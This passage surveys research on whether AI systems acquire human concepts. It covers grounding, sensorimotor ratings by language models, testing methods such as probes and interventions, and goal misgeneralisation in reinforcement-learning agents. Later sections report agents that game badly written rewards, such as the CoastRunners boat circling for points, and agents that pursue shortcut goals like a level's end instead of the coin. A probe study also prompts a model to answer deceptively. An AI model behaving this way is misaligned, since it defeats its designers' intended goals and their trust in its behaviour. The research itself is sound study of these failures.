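Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five things that people call grounding: a connection to things in the world, to perception and movement, to other words, to the shared understanding of people in conversation, and to stored facts. Only the connection to things in the world, which they call referential grounding, bears directly on Harnad's problem. They argue that some language models acquire it when developers train them further on people's ratings, because this gives the models the right kind of causal history. Raters tend to prefer true answers about pears to false ones, so this training favours internal states that track pears. On this view, a text-only model might refer to pears while a model with a camera might not, because having a camera doesn't determine what an internal state has the function of tracking. They add that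 reference doesn't amount to understanding.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, also look to history, and propose that facts outside an AI system, such as how it was trained, fix what its outputs are about. In their example, a bank's program, SmartCredit, gives a customer called Lucie a score of 550, and the bank refuses her a mortgage. Lucie asks what makes that number a measure of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the program's neural network, with its roughly 150,000 weighted connections, but this doesn't help, because the same network could have ended up predicting people's favourite films if it had been trained on different data. On Cappelen and Dever's view, the score measures creditworthiness because the designers trained the network to match scores that human assessors had given to millions of earlier customers. They adapt Kripke's account of names, in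 which a name goes on referring to whatever its first users attached it to, and leave out the parts that apply only to human beings.

On this account, Lucie's score can be about creditworthiness and still be badly wrong, for example because the network gives too much weight to her interest in French films. This counts in the account's favour, since a mistake has to be about something. It also shows that an agent can refer to something without understanding it well. Burge's patient has the concept *arthritis* in the externalist sense, but he understands the disease too poorly to diagnose it. To share a concept with us for a given purpose, an agent must also draw the right inferences and judge new cases correctly, and we need experiments to find out whether it does.

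### Ratings of smell, touch and movement

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared people's and language models' ratings of about 4,442 English words. The human ratings came from two existing collections. In one, 829 people rated words on scales such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to picture the thing is. In the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experience the thing through each of six senses (counting sensations inside the body as one) and through movements of five parts of the body. For example, they rated how much they experience a flower by smelling. The models received almost the same instructions, but the researchers asked them what human beings experience, because the models kept replying that they had no body when asked about their own experience.

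A rank correlation of 1 means that a model ordered the words as people did, and 0 means that the two orders were unrelated. GPT-4 reached 0.93 for how good or bad a thing is, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for movements of the hand and arm. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), reports 0.58 for the foot and leg.

People also disagree with one another, so Xu and colleagues made a second check: whether each model agreed with individual raters less than those raters agreed among themselves. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence of lower agreement.

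| Model | Images in training | General scales, such as pleasantness (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | no | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | no | 2 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 fell short on two of the senses, hearing and smell. Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak results on movement. People seldom write about what their bodies are doing, so text may contain little to learn from, or knowledge of movement may depend on having a body. They can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

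The test measures what a model can report about human senses, which is different from having them. A person born without a sense of smell could give good smell ratings for "flower" after hearing people talk about flowers all their life. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings and tested it on a separate set of words. They compared how similar the words were to each other in the model's ratings and in people's ratings. The correlation between the two rose from 0.19 to 0.72 after training. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58 for English words. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but training on them also raised the correlation for movement from 0.11 to 0.35.

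So a model can come much closer to human sensory ratings without gaining any senses. However, when Wu and colleagues trained it in a question-and-answer format instead, its ratings hardly improved. Training on the ratings probably taught the model, in part, how to rate, which is no use to an agent working in a kitchen.

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, found a similar split in 21 newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They first asked the models to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, against an estimated 0.87 between groups of people. They also asked the models to list whatever came to mind for 293 abstract words, such as "justice", and sorted the answers into sensations and actions, inner states, social matters and verbal associations. They then measured whether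 models and people gave each kind of answer to the same words. The best model scored 0.38, against about 0.97 for people. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did. Larger models did better at rating but not at listing.

The models seem to have much of the information but use it only when a question calls for it. This matters for an agent because nobody will ask it how easily a pear squashes before it packs the shopping. Part of the gap may be stylistic, because developers train models to answer like helpful assistants. Chlapanis and colleagues found that models without this later training matched people's lists somewhat better, but still fell well short.

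### What images add

Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4, which was trained on images, had its largest advantage over GPT-3.5, which was not, on the scales most closely tied to vision. In the earlier version of their study, the correlation for the visual scale was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4. GPT-4 also did better on touch, perhaps because people learn about shapes by both sight and touch, so knowledge of one sense carries over to the other. The strength of a scale's link to vision accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, and for 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM.

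This is suggestive, but GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides images, and OpenAI has not disclosed most of them. There is also contrary evidence. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performs about as well as GPT-4. GPT-4o-mini does take images, yet in Wu and colleagues' test its visual ratings correlated at −0.08 with people's before the extra training.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, compared text-only models with vision-language models that developers had built on top of them, so the two models in each pair had most of their training in common. The test had 1,400 multiple-choice questions, such as whether frying fish is louder than steaming it, and whether a person's elbows are above their hips when their hands are behind their back. Across four pairs, the models with vision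 scored only 2.3 percentage points higher on average, so learning from pictures doesn't automatically improve what a model can say about the physical world. The best of all the models tested got 69 per cent, against 86 per cent for people. The models are old and these scores are out of date, but the small difference within pairs is better evidence about the effect of images than the comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-3.5.

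### Picking out the ripe pear

Yang and colleagues asked all their questions in words, so their result doesn't show that vision is useless for applying words to things. However well a text-only model describes ripe pears, it can't find them in a bowl because, unlike a model with a camera, it can't see the bowl.

An agent's senses also affect which mistakes it is likely to make. Bartlett pears turn yellow as they ripen, but Anjous stay green. An agent with a camera and no sense of touch could learn from Bartletts that ripe pears are yellow, and would then mistake ripe Anjous for unripe ones. A person would squeeze the pear to check. Adding a sense helps when it detects something that separates the intended concept from a shortcut, as touch would help the agent separate ripeness from yellowness.

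People who lack a sense are in a similar position for some purposes. People blind from birth use colour words competently and know a good deal about colours, but Yang and colleagues cite a study in which blind participants had significant difficulty sorting animals by colour. It would be odd to conclude that blind people don't know what "red" refers to, even though they can't match paint by eye.

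None of these experiments gave a model a body, so they don't show whether handling things would change its concepts. To find out, researchers could test a model on unfamiliar objects, train it to control a robot, and test it again. Better gripping alone wouldn't show that its concepts had changed, because the model might learn to hold soft pears gently without changing how it uses the word "ripe".

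For some concepts, the lack of a body hardly matters. The shopkeeper's agent can sort complaints without one because the emails it classifies are text. It may misjudge how angry a customer is because it has never waited three weeks for a parcel, but it can read every word the customer wrote. To judge whether a pear is ripe, an agent needs help from someone who can touch it. It can ask the person in the kitchen to press near the stem and, if the flesh gives, tell them to eat the pear today.

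## How can we tell which concept an agent is using?

Suppose an agent with a camera sorts a crate of Bartlett pears into ripe and unripe without a mistake. To find out whether it is using *ripe* or only *yellow*, someone could give it a few ripe Anjous, which are green.

### Cases that separate a concept from a shortcut

Sorting the Anjous is a behavioural separation test, which uses cases where the intended concept and a suspected shortcut give different answers. Let $c(x)$ be the answer that the intended concept gives for case $x$, $s(x)$ the answer that the shortcut gives, and $a(x)$ the agent's answer. The test uses only the set $D$ of cases where $c(x) \neq s(x)$, and the score is the share of them in which the agent agrees with the intended concept:

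$$\text{score} = \frac{|\{x \in D : a(x) = c(x)\}|}{|D|}$$

With yes-or-no answers, an agent scores 1 if it follows the intended concept and 0 if it follows the shortcut. A score near 0.5 suggests that the agent is guessing, mixing the two rules, or following another rule.

An agent can do well on an ordinary test while using a different concept from the one people mean. Suppose colour correctly indicates ripeness in 980 of a crate's 1,000 pears. An agent that judges ripeness by colour alone will be right about 98 per cent of the pears but wrong about all of the other 20. Rane and colleagues mention an image classifier that learned to apply the word "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves in its pictures. A tester would need pictures of wolves on grass and of other animals in snow to catch that mistake.

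A good score rules out only the shortcuts that the test's designers thought of. An agent that correctly judges whether Anjou pears are ripe might be going by size, in which case it would fail on a small ripe pear. A bad score could mean that the agent lacks the concept, or that it has the concept but acts on something else, as a robot rewarded for speed might.

### Why an easier task is more telling

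An agent may also fail a test just because the test is hard. Suppose someone speeds up the ball in Pong and the agent starts to lose. It may have been following the opponent's paddle, or it may have been following the ball and can't keep up.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) therefore made games easier instead. In Pong, the opponent moves down when the ball is below its paddle and up when the ball is above it, so the opponent's position is a good guide to the ball's height. In one altered version, the opponent stands still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. This takes away the only guide for a player who watches the opponent, but doesn't affect a player who watches the ball. Blüml and colleagues didn't have the game's source code, so they made the change by overwriting values in the game's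 memory while it ran.

The advantage of the easier version can be put as a ratio, which measures how strongly worse play counts in favour of the shortcut:

$$\frac{P(\text{worse play} \mid \text{agent uses the shortcut})}{P(\text{worse play} \mid \text{agent uses the intended concept})}$$

Suppose a faster ball makes play worse with probability 0.9 if the agent follows the paddle and 0.8 if it follows the ball. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so worse play is very weak evidence that the agent follows the paddle. If a motionless opponent makes play worse with probability 0.9 in an agent that follows the paddle and 0.1 in one that follows the ball, the ratio is 9, and worse play is much stronger evidence.

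The designer of an altered game can be wrong about whether it is easier, so Blüml and colleagues had people play 15 games and an altered version of each. People's scores rose in 13 of the games but fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the alteration was a new maze. An agent's failure in the new maze is therefore weaker evidence that it relies on a shortcut than its failure against a motionless opponent.

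A motionless opponent should make the game easier, but it also produces screens that the network never saw in training. This alone might make an agent play worse, even if it does follow the ball. A tester could check this by making an equally visible change that should matter to neither rule, such as recolouring the score. If the agent plays as before, unfamiliar screens are a less likely explanation for its trouble with the motionless opponent.

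### Which of these three is the odd one out?

Unlike separation tests, similarity judgements don't require researchers to suspect a particular shortcut, because they compare how an agent and a person group things in general. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures, such as a wine glass, a teacup and an egg, and picks the one that doesn't belong. The task avoids rating scales, which people use in different ways.

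A vision network can take the same test without answering in words. Researchers record its internal activity for each picture and work out the similarity $S$ of every pair. The network's choice is the picture left out of the most similar pair. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, turn the similarities into probabilities, so that the chance of choosing $a$ from $a$, $b$ and $c$ is

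$$P(a) = \frac{e^{S_{bc}/T}}{e^{S_{ab}/T} + e^{S_{ac}/T} + e^{S_{bc}/T}},$$

where a larger $T$ makes the choices more random. If $T$ is 1, the wine glass and the teacup have a similarity of 3, and the egg has a similarity of 1 to each, the egg is the odd one out with a probability of 0.79.

No network can match everyone's choices on this task, because people disagree with one another. Avitan and Golan used a collection of 4.7 million choices among photographs of 1,854 objects. In one part of it, 30 people judged the same 1,000 sets of three, and the majority view of the others predicted a person's choice only 67.8 per cent of the time. Guessing would get a third right, so a network's score of 60 per cent is much closer to the level of human agreement than to chance.

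The result also depends on which objects go into the test. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) tested several vision networks on sets of three images at different levels of detail. When the sets tested the boundaries between categories, the networks agreed with people's majority choices 70 to 94 per cent of the time, against an estimated human ceiling of 89 per cent. When the three images showed broadly different things, the networks agreed only 36 to 57 per cent of the time, while people agreed with one another about 62 per cent of the time. One network placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of their similar texture, colour or background, an error that a test of category boundaries alone would have missed.

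Before comparing a network with people, researchers often weight its internal features so that its choices match human ones as closely as possible. This is reasonable if the network has the right features in the wrong proportions, but it makes the comparison less informative. Avitan and Golan fitted 20 vision networks to human choices, then used each network to generate artificial "human" data. They refitted all 20 to those data and checked whether the network that had generated them fit best. Even with millions of artificial choices, it did so less than 80 per cent of the time. In real experiments, the true explanation may not be among the candidates, so the best-fitting network may well work quite differently from people.

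### Comparing whole patterns of similarity

Representational similarity analysis compares two systems across every pair in a set of objects. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe the steps. Researchers show a system each object and record its activity pattern, a list of numbers from its neurons or artificial units. They then calculate how different each pair of patterns is. A common measure is

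$$D_{ij} = 1 - \text{corr}(\mathbf{x}_i, \mathbf{x}_j),$$

where $\mathbf{x}_i$ and $\mathbf{x}_j$ are the patterns for objects $i$ and $j$. Researchers can also fill in such a table from people's judgements. The last step is to correlate the two systems' tables. Nili and colleagues recommend comparing only the order of the differences, because there is usually no reason to expect the numbers themselves to be proportional. When no two differences are equal, Spearman's rank correlation does this:

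$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs and $d$ is the gap between a pair's ranks in the two tables. The calculation uses only the differences between objects, so the two systems can have entirely different parts.

The household robot from earlier learned *glass or china* instead of *fragile*. For each pair of four objects, a family member rates from 0 to 10 how differently one should handle the two, and an engineer measures how much the robot's activity patterns for them differ. All the numbers are invented.

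| Pair | Person | Person's rank | Robot | Robot's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wine glass, teacup | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| saucepan, tin | 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| teacup, saucepan | 6 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| teacup, tin | 7 | 4 | 0.7 | 4 |
| wine glass, saucepan | 8 | 5 | 0.8 | 5 |
| wine glass, tin | 9 | 6 | 0.9 | 6 |

The ranks differ by 1 in two rows, so $\sum d^2 = 2$ and $\rho = 1 - 12/210 \approx 0.94$. The robot seems to share the family's concept almost exactly.

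If we replace the teacup with an egg, the person's numbers stay the same, because they would handle an egg much like a teacup. In the robot, the egg's pattern is close to those of the tin (0.2) and the saucepan (0.3) and far from that of the wine glass (1.0). The sum of squared gaps rises to 32 and the correlation falls to 0.09, although the robot has not changed.

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, showed that two systems can judge similarity in different ways and still produce closely matching tables of how similar objects are. They tested two artificial systems whose workings they knew. One compared objects by the distance between their features and the other by the angle between them. The systems' tables correlated strongly for a set of birds and bicycles but weakly for a set of dogs and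 aeroplanes. The researchers argue that such accidental agreement is likely in practice because the usual test images fall into neat hierarchies of categories, which many different features can reproduce.

The analysis can also err in the other direction, by showing a difference between representations that carry the same information. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example with four units that respond to directions. If the units prefer north, east, south and west, a northward and an eastward arrow activate different units, and the similarity of their patterns is 0. If all four preferences turn by 45 degrees, the similarity of the same two arrows becomes 0.5. Both versions carry the same information about direction, so a system that relies on direction need not work any worse with one than with the other.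 *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defends a more limited use of such comparisons. In its experiments, networks whose representations were nearly identical by the paper's own measure almost always performed alike on the task, but networks with dissimilar representations often did too.

Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, make a narrower comparison, limited to the activity relevant to a particular decision. They find the direction in each system's activity that best separates two categories, such as cats and dogs. Each picture's position along that direction shows how strongly the activity indicates "cat" rather than "dog". They then correlate the two systems' positions for the same pictures. Two systems can make equally many mistakes and still have a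 low correlation if they make them on different pictures. The correlation was about 0.57 between the brain activity of two monkeys, and averaged 0.29 between monkeys and 43 vision networks. However, the direction that best separates the categories may not be the one the system uses to decide.

### Heat maps and probes

Researchers can look inside an agent with a heat map, or saliency map, which colours each part of a picture according to how much it affects the network's output. Blüml and colleagues report that heat maps of Pong agents highlight the ball and both paddles, so nobody could tell from such a map that the agent relies on the opponent's paddle.

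People read heat maps badly even when there are only two possibilities. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each. The captions were always correct for some networks and often wrong for others. To learn whether a network relied on the picture or the caption, they tested it on pictures without captions, a behavioural separation test. They then showed 50 people heat maps from two of the networks and asked how important the picture and the caption were. People answered correctly 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

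A probe is a simple model that researchers train to read a chosen concept off a network's internal activity. An engineer could record the robot's activity $h$ for several hundred fragile and sturdy objects, and fit weights $w$ so that the score

$$w \cdot h = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots$$

is high for fragile objects and low for the others. If the score also works for new objects, the robot's activity contains information about fragility, or about something that goes with it. The new objects should therefore include eggs and plastic tumblers.

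A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses what the probe finds. The ball's position is already in the pixels of a Pong screen, so finding it a few layers into the network may show only that the network has kept it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, warns that later layers may never use the information, and that a powerful enough probe can succeed by exploiting noise. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes one precaution, a control task in which researchers give words random labels and train a second probe to predict them. If the second probe does as well as the first, the first may only have memorised which word has which label.

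### Concept activation vectors

Kim and colleagues went a step beyond probes by measuring how a concept affects a network's output. To define *striped*, they collect pictures of striped things and random other pictures, and train a linear classifier to separate the network's activity for the two sets. The concept activation vector $v$ is the direction at right angles to the boundary between them, pointing towards the striped examples. If $f_k(h)$ is the network's score for class $k$, such as *zebra*, when its activity is $h$, then its sensitivity to the concept is

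$$S = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0}\frac{f_k(h + \epsilon v) - f_k(h)}{\epsilon} = \nabla f_k(h) \cdot v.$$

Kim and colleagues measure how fast the zebra score rises as the network's activity moves in the striped direction. They calculate this for every zebra picture and report the share of pictures for which it is positive. Even a random set of pictures yields a direction, so they repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep only concepts whose share differs reliably from one half.

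In the experiment with captions, this measure agreed closely with the behavioural test. Kim and colleagues also tried it on a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs. The network often graded mild disease as moderate. According to the measure, a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with more advanced disease was influencing the network's "mild" grade, which may explain the errors. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the network to give these aneurysms less weight.

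There are two problems with the measure. The share of positive results ignores their size, so a concept that nudges every zebra score very slightly gets the same 100 per cent as one that decides them all. The vector may also point partly in the wrong direction, as an invented example shows. Suppose unit A in the robot's network responds to fragility and to the brightness of the room, and unit B responds to brightness alone. The best way to read off fragility is to subtract B from A, which gives $v = (1, -1)$. Now suppose the robot ignores fragility and simply moves more slowly in dim rooms, so that its slowness doesn't depend on A and falls by 1 for each unit of B. Its sensitivity to fragility comes out as

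$$0 \times 1 + (-1) \times (-1) = 1.$$

The result is positive even though fragility has no effect on how the robot moves. On average, *fragile* and *sturdy* objects differ only in unit A, so the direction $(1, 0)$ would have given the correct answer of 0. Real networks have this problem too. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) tested the standard vectors on artificial birds, for which the true importance of each part was known, and found that noise could make a network's sensitivity to wings appear negative when it should have been positive.

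### Changing the internal state

Researchers can test directly whether a network uses an internal state by changing that state and watching what happens. They can remove part of the activity (ablation) or push it in a chosen direction (steering).

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested an existing probe for truth in this way. They gave Gemma-2-9B, a small language model, factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. A second network broke the model's activity into thousands of features, each with a strength $f_i$ and a direction $d_i$. Tiwari and colleagues listed the features that the probe weighted most and the features to which the model's answer was most sensitive. The lists had only about 12 per cent of their features in common. They then removed a chosen set $R$ of features by subtraction,

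$$\tilde{h} = h - \sum_{i \in R} f_i d_i,$$

and let the model finish its answer. Removing 16 features from both lists changed 13 per cent of answers, and removing 54 changed 27 per cent. Removing 16 features that mattered only to the probe changed 6 per cent, and removing random features changed 1 per cent.

Choosing the features on half of the statements and testing them on the other half made the gap smaller, at 12 per cent against 8.5. So the features that mattered only to the probe had some effect, but less than their weight in the probe would suggest. It is also unclear whether the influential features stand for truth. Of 90 changed answers in one test, 86 went from "True" to "False", and the model became no more accurate. A feature that merely favoured the word "True" could produce the same pattern.

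In steering, researchers add a direction to the activity instead, $h' = h + a\lVert h \rVert w$, where $a$ sets the strength. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the direction that best detects a concept was not the best one for steering in any of three language models, for either truthfulness or sentiment. The best steering directions were closer to the difference between the average activity with the concept and without it, which in the robot example is $(1, 0)$ and not $(1, -1)$. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions that strongly affect later processing. The restricted probes steered much better, and their median accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent. Much of what makes an ordinary probe poor for steering therefore adds little to its accuracy.

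Interventions give misleading results when they do more than the researcher intended. A strong enough push in almost any direction will disrupt a network, so a change in behaviour doesn't by itself show which concept the network was using. Tiwari and colleagues checked that the model still answered "True" or "False" after each removal. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions only at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences equally, though they point out that those strengths may not disturb the task itself equally.

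These recent tests used language models, but the same approach could separate the two kinds of failure in a Pong agent. If a probe can read the ball's position from the network, researchers could alter that internal position without changing the screen. If the paddle then moved to match the altered position, the agent would be using the information. If the paddle kept following the opponent, and other ways of altering the position also made no difference, the agent would have information about the ball without acting on it.

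| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural separation test | Whether choices follow the intended concept or a known shortcut | Other shortcuts; whether the agent lacks the concept or acts on something else |
| Odd-one-out task | Whether the agent groups things as people do | What the grouping depends on |
| Representational similarity analysis | Whether two systems order the tested pairs alike | Which features produce the order; what happens with other objects |
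| Heat map | Which parts of a picture affect the output | What the agent uses those parts for |
| Probe | Whether internal activity contains the information | Whether the agent uses it |
| Concept activation vector | Whether a small push towards the concept would raise an output | How much the concept matters; whether the vector mixes in something else |
| Intervention | Whether changing an internal state changes behaviour | Whether that state stands for the concept; side effects |

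## What do agents trained only on reward learn?

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, jumps over obstacles, dodges enemies and collects a coin at the far right. An agent can learn the game from the picture on the screen and a reward for touching the coin. If someone then moves the coin to the middle of the level, the agent usually runs past it to the end.

### Why reward leaves the concept open

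The designer of such an agent has the concept *coin* in mind but, as with the ball in Pong, nothing in the reward identifies it. Let $R$ be the reward for touching the coin and $R'$ an equal reward for reaching the right-hand end. If every training level has its coin at the end, the agent earns both at the same moments, so for any policy

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R'_t\right].$$

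The training algorithm would therefore make the same adjustments whichever reward the designer had written. Training on more levels of the same kind doesn't help, because the two rewards would be equal on those levels too. The same is true of any other feature that always accompanies the reward, just as every emerald observed in Goodman's example was both green and grue.

Training still produces one policy rather than another, so something other than the reward must determine which one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect an agent to learn a shortcut instead of the intended goal when the shortcut is easier to learn, either because it relies on simpler features or because it provides more frequent feedback along the way. They compare this with evolution, which selects for having descendants but produced people who care more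 about food and love.

### The coin experiment

Langosco and colleagues trained their agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 different computer-generated levels. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level in training, but in the test it could be anywhere the agent could reach.

The number of coins an agent collects is a poor measure of whether it has learned to seek them, because the route to the end of a level often passes through the coin. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would hit a coin it couldn't see. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. Even that small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

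The agent had not become incompetent. It still jumped and dodged its way through unfamiliar levels, but to the wrong place. This is goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in situations unlike those of training. Langosco and colleagues make "competent pursuit" precise by comparing two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$. Either something with a goal produced it, or something with fixed reactions and no goal did. If both are equally likely beforehand, then

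$$P(\text{goal} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{goal}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{goal}}(\tau) + p_{\text{no goal}}(\tau)}.$$

An agent misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in a new situation and its behaviour fits a goal-directed explanation better than one without a goal. In a test on artificial paths through a 20-by-20 grid, a path that led efficiently to the goal's old location was judged goal-directed with a probability of 0.9999, compared with 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it hit a memorised route. The calculation is only practical in very small worlds, so the coin agent was judged by watching it play.

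A badly written reward causes a different problem. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that circled a lagoon hitting the same three targets and outscored human players by 20 per cent without finishing the race. That agent earned a high reward for something its designers didn't want, and rewriting the reward would fix this. The coin agent earned a low reward, even though its reward was already written correctly.

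The coin agent's shortcut might have been to head for the wall at the end of the level, rather than to run to the right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right.

The wall did affect another part of the same network, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The training algorithm uses this estimate to judge whether an action went better than expected. The estimate was highest just before the wall, and seeing a coin made no clear difference to it. The network had therefore learned two different shortcuts from the same reward, neither of which was the coin.

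This evidence doesn't establish whether the agent could tell a coin from the scenery. Its network might contain information about coins that it doesn't use to choose moves. Testing this would take the same kind of probe and intervention that would distinguish the two failures in Pong.

### Corners, colours and keys

Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in mazes. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, a mouse learned to go to that corner and ignored cheese elsewhere. When they then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner during training, the mouse still relied on location until the region was quite large.

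In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When tested with a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. Whether this was a mistake is debatable, because "yellow thing" and "line" fit the training equally well, and the agent's designers could have meant either.

A third maze had keys and chests. The agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and opening one used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching. When this ratio was reversed, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for before opening the last chest. It sometimes got stuck trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed what it was carrying. The agent treated keys as worth having in themselves, whereas one that shared the human concept *key* would have inferred that a key is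 only useful if there is a chest to open.

### Atari games that get easier

These researchers built their training levels around a known ambiguity. The Pong agent's habit of following the opponent's paddle is more worrying in one respect, because nobody planned it. To find out how common such habits are, Blüml and colleagues used memory edits like the one in Pong to build HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 altered versions of 33 Atari games. Most of these versions are easier than the original or differ only in appearance.

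The table gives typical scores before and after four of these changes, for agents trained with two widely used algorithms called PPO and IMPALA.

| Change | PPO before | PPO after | IMPALA before | IMPALA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still as the ball approaches the agent | 18 | −15 | 9 | 6 |
| Freeway: all the cars stop | 31 | 8 | 33 | 35 |
| Boxing: the agent's boxer turns red | 99 | −1 | 94 | −3 |
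| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 | 0 | 6,244 | 0 |

In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a motorway, and a person would probably do no worse when the traffic stops. To compare the agents with people, about 130 participants were each given one game. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and the altered version for 15 minutes each. People scored higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15, after adjusting for the score from random play, and the other pixel-based agents did worse.

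The Pong scores are good evidence that reward doesn't determine which concept an agent learns. PPO and IMPALA learned the same game from the same reward, but keeping the opponent still ruined PPO's play and barely affected IMPALA's. IMPALA scored lower than PPO in the ordinary game but much higher after the change, so anyone choosing between them by their ordinary scores would have picked the agent that depended on the opponent. Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA may be more robust because of how it collects experience and updates its policy, but they didn't test this.

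The results for Kangaroo are harder to interpret. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to reach her joey. Without monkeys or coconuts she can walk there safely, yet neither agent scored any points in that version. The game also gives points for punching monkeys, and Blüml and colleagues say that agents put fighting enemies ahead of rescuing the joey. Part of the problem is therefore that the score rewards something other than the rescue, as in CoastRunners. The other part is that the agents couldn't switch to rescuing the joey when there were no monkeys to punch.

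One possible remedy is to give the agent objects instead of pixels. Blüml and colleagues tested several agents of this kind, some of which received a list of the objects on the screen with their positions and sizes. Recolouring objects hardly affected most of these agents. The most robust agent used decision trees and a concept bottleneck, which passes decisions through named human concepts. It lost less than 30 per cent of its performance in 9 of the 15 games.

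Most changes to how a game works still lowered scores sharply. In Boxing, the score of an agent whose input masked out the background fell only from 94 to 80 when its boxer turned red, but to −53 when the two boxers swapped starting positions. The ordinary PPO agent scored 57 after the swap. An agent can know which things on the screen are objects, such as the ball and the opponent's paddle in Pong, without knowing which of them matter or why.

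### Predicting what an agent will go for

If reward doesn't determine what an agent learns to pursue, its training history might. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied this in small mazes containing coloured shapes. An agent trained to find a red cross, for example, earned 1 point for reaching it and lost 0.1 for every other step, so it did best by going there directly. The three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring) gave 12 possible goals.

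Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal. They then trained a copy of each agent on each of the eight red or black goals, leaving out the blue goals because they would have mirrored the red ones. This gave them 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 in all.

To see what these agents would pursue, Brown and Young put them in mazes with two objects and recorded which one they reached first, if either. The researchers added a new colour and two new shapes, so there were 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent faced each pair 100 times. The agents had not been trained how to choose between the objects, so they might have chosen erratically.

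They didn't. Brown and Young gave every object a score $s$ for each agent, much like the ratings of chess players, and assumed that the agent would choose A over B with probability

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

This only works if the choices are fairly consistent. No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, they correctly predicted which object the agent preferred 89.73 per cent of the time, on average, across almost 300 agents, some of which had trained with a second object in the maze that earned no reward.

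The agents generally preferred shape to colour. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred other crosses to other red things, but the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Crosses were the easiest feature for these networks to learn, and black, the colour of the maze walls, was the hardest. The agent in Langosco and colleagues' maze chose colour over shape, so these results don't show that reinforcement learning favours shapes in general. Which feature an agent learns to pursue depends on the particular features involved, and probably on the network and how the objects are drawn.

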